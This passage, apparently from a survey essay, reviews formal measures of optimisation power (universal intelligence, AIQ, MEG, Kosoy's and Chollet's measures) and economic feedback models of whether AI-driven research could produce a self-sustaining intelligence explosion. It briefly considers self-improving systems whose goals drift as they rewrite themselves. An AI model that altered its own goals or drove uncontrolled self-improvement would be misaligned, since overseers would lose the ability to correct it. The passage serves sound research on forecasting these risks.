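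Researchers studying a self-improving system may want to use each version as the default for the next. The follow-up suggests requiring that the scores for successive steps add up to the score for the whole improvement. Measures that meet the six requirements can do this only if s does not depend on the default. The standard-deviation measure fails because each new version has a different spread. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst utilities works. An imaginary disaster could still lower all the scores, but by the same factor, so comparisons between gains would not change.

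If the goal changes, the comparison no longer works, because s can depend on the utility function in many ways and the requirements don't determine which is right. Like Yudkowsky's bits, expected utility has a ceiling and doesn't account for how difficult the problem was or how much computing power the system used.

The result applies only to measures that use a single utility function to compare a default distribution with an achieved one, so it does not cover measures of other quantities, such as how much research a system completes with a fixed amount of computing power.

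## Averaging over many tasks, or inferring the goal

Bits of optimisation and expected utility both score a system on one task with one given goal. A system that improves itself may learn new tasks, and its goals may change when it rewrites its own code. One response is to average a system's results over an enormous range of tasks. Another is to infer its goal from its behaviour and measure how strongly it pursues that goal.

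### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who criticised Yudkowsky's measure in bits in 2008, had already worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a measure that averages performance over many tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Nearly any task fits this framework. In chess, for example, the environment supplies the opponent's moves and rewards the agent for winning.

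The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = the sum of 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ) over all environments μ

where V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer can simulate and that never pays more than 1 in total. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

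Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They follow Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will tend to do well in the environments that count most. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. An environment's simplicity also doesn't determine how easy it is. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

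Suppose there were only three environments. In "fixed button", the same button always gives a reward. In "alternating buttons", the agent must press a different button each time. The third environment is chess. The program lengths and rewards in the table are invented.

| Environment | Weight | Deep Blue | Basic learner | Learner with longer memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed button (2 bits) | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
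| Alternating buttons (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chess (10 bits) | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal intelligence | | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Deep Blue comes last because it can only play chess, and chess takes a long program to describe. Legg and Hutter argue that the full sum would rank agents like these in the same order. AIXI, a theoretical agent, is at the top of their scale. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

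Nobody can calculate the full sum. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires checking all the shorter ones, but some programs run forever, and no general method can tell which. AIXI is impossible to build for the same reason. Legg and Hutter present their formula as a definition that practical tests can approximate.

### Testing agents on random programs

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test and called its result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates random programs and uses each one as an environment. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so simple environments appear more often. The tester can then average the rewards without knowing how complex any environment is.

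Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction for producing random symbols. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, including those that would never stop. They ran each remaining program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

Legg and Veness tested several learning agents. The simplest tracked only the average reward for each action, while the most sophisticated, MC-AIXI, built a model of its environment and planned ahead. When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, AIQ ranked the agents in the order they expected. In shorter trials MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others, apparently because it needed longer to learn its model, so the ranking depends partly on the length of the trial.

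AIQ's way of comparing agents is well suited to tracking growth. Legg and Veness run an agent and its successor on the same sample of programs, so neither gets an easier test. But MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when they let it search through more possible futures, so AIQ does not separate skill from computing power. Legg and Hutter had deliberately left resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

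It is also unclear how well AIQ would predict a system's ability to improve AI. Programs of fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, many programs of about 30 symbols produced environments that Legg and Veness found incomprehensible, and neither kind looks much like AI research.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*. Switching to another machine changes any Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. This is harmless for many purposes, but in universal intelligence each bit of difference doubles or halves an environment's weight.

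Suppose a new reference machine has chess built in, so that chess takes only 1 bit. It can still run any program written for the old machine, but each one takes nine extra bits. The two button games now take 11 and 12 bits. Deep Blue's score rises from 0.001 to 0.5, while the score of the learner with the longer memory falls from 0.34 to 0.0007.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even AIXI is vulnerable to this. Given an AIXI designed for one reference machine, one can construct an environment that gives no reward forever if an agent takes the same first action as that AIXI, and maximum reward forever if it takes any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. On that machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

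Leike and Hutter also proved that any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that permanently punishes any departure from that behaviour. Hutter had described universal intelligence as objective in 2012, but in 2015 he and Leike called it "entirely subjective".

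These machines are contrived, and Legg and Veness had expected a simple, natural machine to give sensible results. Several small changes to BF made no important difference to their results, but they tried no other language. Leike and Hutter consider allowing only machines that can run a standard machine's programs with few extra bits. Somebody would still have to choose the standard machine, and the rule might not exclude much, since the machine that ruins AIXI's score needs only about ten extra bits.

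Researchers who fix one reference machine in advance can compare successive versions of a system consistently. But the choice of machine determines how much each ability counts, so progress could appear to be speeding up under one reasonable choice and not under another.

### Can a bounded score register an explosion?

Universal intelligence always lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot keep growing by a fixed amount, let alone explode. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers whether this makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

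Hutter first separates intelligence from speed. If a simulated world ran on faster and faster computers, and its inhabitants and their surroundings sped up together, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world appeared to slow down. People outside would see everything in the simulation happen faster, until they could no longer follow it. Eventually it might look to them like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, and that even a real intelligence explosion might go unobserved. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes a simpler argument from the computer scientist Toby Walsh that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

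Speed can still help an agent if its environment does not speed up too, because the agent then has more time to think about each decision. Hutter expects it to decide better, up to some limit. He finds an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms, but he offers no calculation to support this. If he is right, self-sustaining acceleration would be much less likely, because by definition it has to happen without extra computing power.

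Hutter argues that intelligence could not explode in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, because perfect play is easy to learn and nothing can beat it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching through every possible game is beyond any practical computer, so programs can keep getting closer to it. Suppose perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1, and the best program at time t has intelligence t. Nothing dramatic happens as t approaches 1. But rescaling the score I to 1/(1 − I) makes the same programs infinitely intelligent at time 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since adding 0.001 to a program's score makes it only slightly better. He admits that tiny differences near the top might still decide which agent survives.

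The weights in universal intelligence make the problem worse. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is one environment of each complexity, starting at 1 bit. Suppose also that each version of a system earns the full reward in every environment up to a certain complexity and nothing in the rest.

| Version | Highest complexity mastered | Universal intelligence I | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 2 |
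| 2 | 2 bits | 0.75 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 bits | 0.938 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 bits | 0.996 | 256 |

The complexity that the system can handle grows exponentially, doubling each time. Universal intelligence rises by less and less, because complex environments carry so little weight, while the last column grows faster than exponentially. A test based on random sampling would soon be unable to measure the system's progress. If a fifth version mastered everything up to 16 bits, a tester would have to try about 65,000 random programs, on average, to find one that it failed.

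How much this matters depends on where people are on the scale. If they are near the bottom, a system could become vastly more capable than any human long before the ceiling affected its score. Hutter doubted that people are already close to the top, but he could not rule it out.

### Chollet's learning efficiency

An agent that learns quickly wastes fewer turns and collects more reward, so universal intelligence indirectly rewards what Legg and Hutter call being "data efficient". François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made efficient learning the whole definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. In simplified form, his measure for a single task is

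efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is hard when the practice examples reveal little about how to do the real task. The scorer averages the results over a chosen set of tasks.

Suppose three versions of a system all learn to play a new game equally well. The game's difficulty is 450 units and each version starts with 50 units of prior knowledge, but they need 400, 200 and 100 units of practice. Their efficiencies are 1, 1.8 and 3. A score based on skill would show no progress, but Chollet's measure would show an improvement in learning.

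However, a self-improving system can pass on what it has learned. If a fourth version inherits 200 more units of knowledge and still needs 100 units of practice, its efficiency drops to about 1.3, even though it plays just as well and has more knowledge. Chollet's measure is therefore better at detecting improvements in learning than increases in power. His formula also omits computing power, so it counts a version as an improvement if it needs fewer examples because it processes each one for a thousand times longer. As with universal intelligence, the exact quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them directly.

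### Systems that return to a target

Universal intelligence assumes that the agent is trying to maximise its reward. If an AI system changes its goals while rewriting itself, it may score badly just because it no longer pursues that reward. Inferring the goal from behaviour avoids this problem, but everything counts as a perfect optimiser unless trivial goals are excluded. For example, a falling stone perfectly achieves the goals of obeying the laws of physics and of falling exactly as it did.

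Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) deals with this by considering a whole physical system, including both the optimiser and what it acts on. Flint calls it an optimising system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A building site fits the definition because the builders can start with their materials stacked in many different ways, and if a storm knocks down a wall, they rebuild it.

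Neither of the stone's goals meets this standard. Every possible configuration obeys the laws of physics, so that target is no smaller than the range of starting points. If somebody nudges the falling stone, it does not return to its original path. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl qualifies, because Flint's definition doesn't require a mind.

Flint's definition does not divide the system into an optimiser and its surroundings, so applying it does not require imagining the world without the optimiser, which was Armstrong's difficulty with the baseline. It also avoids some odd conclusions, such as that a person's liver is optimising for money because without it the person would die and stop earning. However, an AI, its developers, their data centres and the power supply may all belong to one optimising system, in which case the definition cannot show how much of the improvement comes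 from the AI.

Turning the definition into a score is also difficult. If one in a thousand starting configurations is in the target set, the system could score ten bits, but adding starting configurations would raise the score. A system can also improve by surviving bigger disturbances, and the definition provides no way to convert their size into bits. *Defining optimization*, a page by a research group in agent foundations, says that the field still has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

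### Comparing a system with random programs

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, also measures in bits, but her *goal-directed intelligence* compares a system with randomly written programs. In the simplest case, the utility function is known and beliefs about the environment are fixed. The score is the probability that a random program would achieve at least as much expected utility as the system, converted into bits as before. Kosoy regards this as essentially Yudkowsky's measure with a baseline that favours simple programs.

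The new baseline corrects the enormous score that the original measure gave for writing ten million alternating digits. A few lines of code can write those digits, so a random program has a reasonable chance of succeeding, and the score falls to at most the length of that code. The same applies to a pocket calculator that solves a long subtraction.

If the goal is unknown, the scorer can try different utility functions and subtract from each one's score the number of bits needed to describe it. A system then gets a high score only if it is hard to match at a goal that is easy to describe, which rules out trivial goals. Obeying the laws of physics scores zero bits because every program does it. Behaving exactly as the system did may score a great many bits, but describing that goal takes about as many, so the net score is roughly zero.

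The choice of reference machine matters less here than in universal intelligence. If the beliefs about the environment stay the same, changing the machine shifts every score by at most a fixed number of bits, so two systems whose scores are far enough apart keep their order.

With unlimited time, a short program that tries every possible plan can match any system at any goal, given a description of the goal and the environment. In this version of the measure, no system can therefore score much more than the combined length of the search program and those descriptions, so a huge advance in planning might add nothing to the score. A study of growth would need Kosoy's version that takes computing limits into account.

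### Goals as predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a measure of how well a goal predicts what a system does. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour.

In their main example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

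1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. For each level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its skill.
3. Choose the level that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is a mouse that runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
4. Work out how much better this prediction is than guessing at random.

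The quality of a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. In base two, this is −0.72 for the prediction and −1 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away also scores 1 bit, since its behaviour is just as predictable.

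MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero on MEG for any goal it cannot affect, so it gets no credit for obeying the laws of physics. They also exclude goals about the system's own actions and let the scorer consider only goals about other things, such as the cheese. Otherwise, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation could get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it did. As an alternative, they mention penalising complicated goals, which is similar to Kosoy's correction.

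Two small experiments used a grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while the wind sometimes blew it off course. When the researchers made the agent act more randomly, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score of an agent that played perfectly also fell, because an agent with no goal would be more likely to do well. But the score stayed high if the scorer did not know the goal and had to infer one from the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the real one. MEG can therefore detect that a system is strongly pursuing something without correctly identifying what its designers rewarded.

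For a single decision, MEG is closely related to Garrabrant's proposal, since both use the most random behaviour that achieves a given average result. MEG gives the three versions of the delivery program the same scores as Garrabrant's formula does when its two distributions are swapped, so steady gains in minutes saved again look like acceleration until the score reaches its maximum.

### When the goal changes

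Suppose a modified version of the mouse always avoids the cheese. On a test of how often it gets the cheese, its score would fall from 80 per cent to zero. If the scorer runs MEG over a set that includes every goal that concerns the cheese, the MEG score rises from 0.28 bits to 1 bit, and the best-fitting goal changes from getting the cheese to avoiding it. A measure with a fixed utility function cannot identify the new goal.

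The mouse's behaviour has become more consistent, but avoiding cheese takes no more ability than finding it. No later mouse could score higher on this task. A task with ten choices between two options allows up to 10 bits, even if every choice is easy. The score can therefore rise because a new version has more decisions to make, and a system that has mastered an easy task can outscore one that is making progress on a hard one.

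Comparing versions can also go wrong because MEG covers only the situations that a system meets. Two almost identical versions that make different first moves may end up in different surroundings and get very different scores. Calculating MEG also requires trying out other behaviours in the same environment, which may be impractical for a large AI system. When the goal is unknown, the search can miss the best-fitting goal and underestimate the score, so an apparent rise from one version to the next might only result from a better search.

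Goal inference may be more useful for checking other measures. Before comparing two versions on AIQ or an ordinary test, researchers could check whether both are still trying to do well on it. If the newer one is pursuing something else, a lower score is weak evidence of lower ability.

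## Growth models that measure the strength of the feedback

The formal measures of optimisation power are all attempts to score a system, but economists who study recursive self-improvement mostly measure a feedback loop instead. They ask how much a small gain in AI capability speeds up research, and how much that research adds to the next gain. If each gain speeds up research by more than the next gain requires, algorithmic progress accelerates.

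*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this loop and tries to estimate its strength. Its rough calibration gives the loop a little over half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, but replacing one of the inputs with another published estimate makes the loop strong enough.

### From the Jones equation to the feedback condition

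The model starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. Applied to AI, it describes algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If developers learn to match an old model with a tenth of the compute, algorithmic efficiency A has risen tenfold. One way to track A is to time how long it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The equation is

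dA/dt = L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>φ</sup>

where L is the number of researchers. The exponents are elasticities: one per cent more researchers speeds up progress by λ per cent, and one per cent more efficiency changes it by φ per cent.

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of A is proportional to A<sup>φ−1</sup>, so it rises with A only if φ is above one. A fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate if φ is 0.5 and doubles it if φ is 1.5. The three solutions of Bostrom's equation (linear, exponential and infinite after ten years) have the same form, with φ equal to 0, 1 and 2. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found values of φ well below one, so steady growth has needed more and more researchers.

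AI changes this because it can do some of the research. Let E stand for total research effort, from people and machines together, and let it replace L in the equation. A one per cent rise in A now affects progress in two ways. It changes progress directly by φ per cent, as before. It also raises AI capability by c per cent, which raises research effort by e × c per cent, which speeds up progress by λ × e × c per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

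φ + λ × e × c > 1

If φ is below one, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives the condition in a more useful form:

λ/(1 − φ) × e × c > 1

The first factor is the return to research. The second, e, is the elasticity of research effort to capability, and the third, c, is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The product of the three can stay below one even if AI does all of the research, so in this model a machine able to design better machines is not enough for an explosion, contrary to what I.J. Good assumed.

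While progress is steady, researchers can estimate the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), without estimating λ and φ separately. The growth rate of A equals E<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>φ−1</sup>, so it stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. The return is then the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This shortcut stops working once progress starts to accelerate, which is when people would most want to use it.

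### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks. They define C as the exponential of the index. On this scale, e is roughly the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point, and c is the number of index points gained when the natural logarithm of A rises by one.

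They set the return to research at 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. They set c at 6.5, so a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The condition then holds only if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15 per cent.

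To estimate e, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. The two models are 16 points apart. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spreading that gain evenly over the 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 0.087 per point, which is below the threshold. The product of the three factors is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. Claude would have to make the engineers about twelve times as productive for the product to reach 1.

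The figure for e is the least reliable of the three. The fourfold estimate is the engineers' own, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The engineers were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the distance to a different model. Engineers' time is also only one input to research. If salaries make up a third of research spending, as one estimate for training costs suggests, and the other inputs stay the same, a fourfold gain in engineers' output raises research effort by only about 0.03 per point.

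The calculation may also understate the current strength of the feedback, because it averages over 16 points and the more recent models have probably helped more than the early ones. If the entire gain came from the last eight points, e would be 0.17 over those points, and the loop would already be strong enough.

Another way to estimate e, without surveys, is to suppose that a laboratory can get the same amount of work from either a better model or more copies of a worse one. The paper infers from earlier estimates that a one per cent rise in C is worth as much as 0.15 to 0.3 per cent more copies. Multiplying this figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives e. Nobody outside the laboratories knows that share, but it cannot exceed one. At the upper figure of 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend just over half of its research budget on running AI researchers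 to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget on them would fall slightly short. This assumes that the exchange rate between better models and more copies stays constant, which may be wrong if weaker models cannot do some research, however many copies are run.

The two METR researchers who worked on the paper call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

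### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of the return to research depend on estimates of algorithmic progress, which differ widely. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that efficiency in pretraining (the main phase of training, when a language model learns from huge amounts of text) triples every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the rate depends on the size of the model, and is equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. For all stages of training together, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated a factor of 3.5 a year, and Ho (2026) estimated 10.

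The table keeps the other inputs of the calibration fixed and changes only this one.

| Estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Product of the three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1 | 0.56 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.64 |
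| Ho (2026) | 10 times | 2.1 | 1.18 |

With Ho's latest estimate, the loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. However, research effort may also have grown faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort now grows tenfold a year as well, the return to research goes back to 1. The dates also do not match, because the tripling in efficiency comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, while much of the evidence on staff growth comes from 2022 to 2025, after the hiring boom had begun.

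A deeper problem is that past algorithmic progress may have depended on growing compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of these gains, Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and multiplying the separate reductions would have overstated their combined effect almost threefold.

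They then trained models of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute at larger scales. The extrapolation is long, since their largest Transformer had only about 29 million parameters, but the Transformer's advantage already grew within the experiments.

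Self-sustaining acceleration has to happen with fixed compute, so gains that appear only at larger scales would not contribute to it. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by A or T, whichever is smaller. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect, so c drops from 1 to 0.

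They also suggest that the real limit may be less strict, because developers had more compute every year and so had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed amount. An AI system with a fixed supply of chips would look for different improvements, so we cannot infer from past progress how much it would find.

### Would compute hold research back?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. If AI supplied unlimited researchers but no more chips, the researchers might have to wait for experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

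Suppose research effort starts at 1, with one unit each of compute and labour, weighted equally. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, a hundred times as much labour raises effort only to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. If the elasticity is 2, the same increase in labour raises effort to about 30. The dividing line is an elasticity of one, below which compute eventually becomes a bottleneck. As AI labour grows, e then falls towards zero, and acceleration can continue only if φ is above one. But if φ were above one, even a fixed group of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion, which seems implausible given how research has gone in other industries.

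Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by greatly increasing their compute per employee, the two inputs must be good substitutes.

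When Whitfill and Wu treated all research compute as the input, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which means that compute would not hold research back. But experiments may need to grow with the models they are meant to improve. When Whitfill and Wu instead used the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its best models, the estimate was −0.10. Negative values are meaningless in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. The two estimates differ so much because the price of a unit of computing fell, while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages.

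The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments in advance, although the second estimate is supposed to measure how companies adjust it. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, but Epoch AI's implies 27 times as much research compute per unit of training compute.

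Even if compute is a bottleneck, AI companies can buy more of it with the revenue from better AI. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include this wider economic loop, which they expect to be slower. In their calibration, the strength of the research loop falls 0.44 short of the threshold. If additional training compute had to fill the whole gap, and investment in it grew in proportion to output (a country's GDP or a single company's revenue), each index point would have to raise output by about 7 per cent. This kind of acceleration would not be strictly self-sustaining, because it relies on a growing supply of chips.

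### After AI takes over the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a later stage, when AI can do all of the research. If algorithms then become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. This amounts to setting e × c to 1, so only the return to research matters. Eth and Davidson put the return between 1 and 4 and conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Other published central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. These results are compatible with a product of 0.56 today, because AI still does only part of the research.

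Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research effort as a single quantity that any researcher, however weak, can add to. On that view, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks.

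Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the tasks that haven't been automated, and those tasks come to limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of chips has to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less compute. For both efficiency and capability, progress per unit of growth in research effort has to exceed one.

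For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate of 0.92 by the 0.86 growth rate of research staff, which gives 1.07. (These are continuous rates, equivalent to multiplying by about 2.5 and 2.4 every year.) For capability, he uses the growth in time horizons and the distribution of task lengths to infer how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, and gets 3.45. Both values are above one, but the efficiency value only just. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the ranges only span the published evidence.

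Uncertainty about efficiency growth matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. The figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The highest, 1.17, comes from the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, and on its own would give an efficiency return of 1.36. The lowest, 0.09, counts only the training improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, and on its own would give a return of about 0.1. The model also leaves out experimental compute, so it shows whether AI labour could sustain an acceleration if experiments were not a constraint.

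### What survives a change of units

The feedback condition avoids a problem with every direct measure of capability, because capability cancels out of the product e × c. This product is the percentage change in research effort per one per cent change in capability, multiplied by the percentage change in capability per one per cent change in efficiency. By the chain rule, it equals the percentage change in research effort per one per cent change in efficiency.

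In the calibration, on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, e is 0.087 and c is 6.5, so their product is 0.56. Suppose a researcher instead uses the index itself as the measure of capability, and the current model scores 150. One more point then raises capability by 0.67 per cent instead of multiplying it by 2.7. This changes e to 13 and c to 0.043, but their product is still 0.56. The product also stays the same on any other smooth scale that ranks the systems in the same order. Researchers can therefore test whether algorithmic progress feeds on itself without agreeing on a scale for capability.

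The same method cannot be used to find out whether capability is accelerating, because the answer still depends on the scale. For example, if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, capability grows linearly on the index but exponentially if measured by the exponential of the index.

In the condition for accelerating capability, this dependence appears as an extra term for how c changes as efficiency rises, which Cunningham and colleagues call a *superelasticity*. They think it is close to zero, because the index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But that depends on defining capability as the exponential of the index. If capability is the index itself, c equals 6.5 divided by the index, so c falls as models improve and the extra term is negative.

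The cancellation also requires e and c to refer to the same capability at the same time. The index summarises many benchmarks, so two models with equal scores could differ in how much they help researchers. Replacing the index with a test that ranks models differently could change the product, even though changing the units does not.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists use the average number of people each patient infects to judge whether an outbreak will grow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a similar number for AI research. It describes whether a small additional improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development or fades.

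Burtsev measures capability by how cheaply a fixed set of tasks can be done to a required quality, using a fixed list of prices. For each task, he divides the lowest cost at the start by the lowest cost now and takes the natural logarithm of the result. His variable x is the weighted average of these logarithms. If every task now costs half as much as it did at the start, x has risen by 0.69.

His reproduction number is R = χ × a / σ, where

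- a is the proportional boost to research productivity from one more unit of x, if none of it goes to waste;
- χ is the fraction of the boost that survives testing, integration and deployment in the next system;
- σ is the proportional loss of research productivity per unit of x because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

Suppose a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2. One more unit of x then raises research productivity by 1.5 and lowers it by 2, so R is 0.75 and small improvements fade. People can remain involved even when χ is high, if they review and use the AI's work efficiently.

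The speed of progress does not appear in this formula. Doubling the research budget makes both the boost and the loss arrive twice as fast, so in the simplest version of the model R stays at 0.75. A company can therefore progress very rapidly because it has a lot of money and compute, without any self-amplification. Self-amplification can also be very slow. Suppose R is 1.1, research starts at the speed in Burtsev's scenarios, and an improvement takes half a year to speed up further research. A small additional improvement would then take about 87 years to double, and nobody could distinguish this from ordinary progress. With the same delay and an R of 2, it could double at most once every six months, however large the research budget. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification, and a steep benchmark curve is weak evidence of it.

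Burtsev illustrates this with scenarios in which x runs from 0 today to a limit of 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Research gets harder near the limit, while χ rises from 0.5 towards 1. The scenarios differ only in a. The table gives his dates and the highest R his formula produces in each scenario.

| Scenario | a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
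|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

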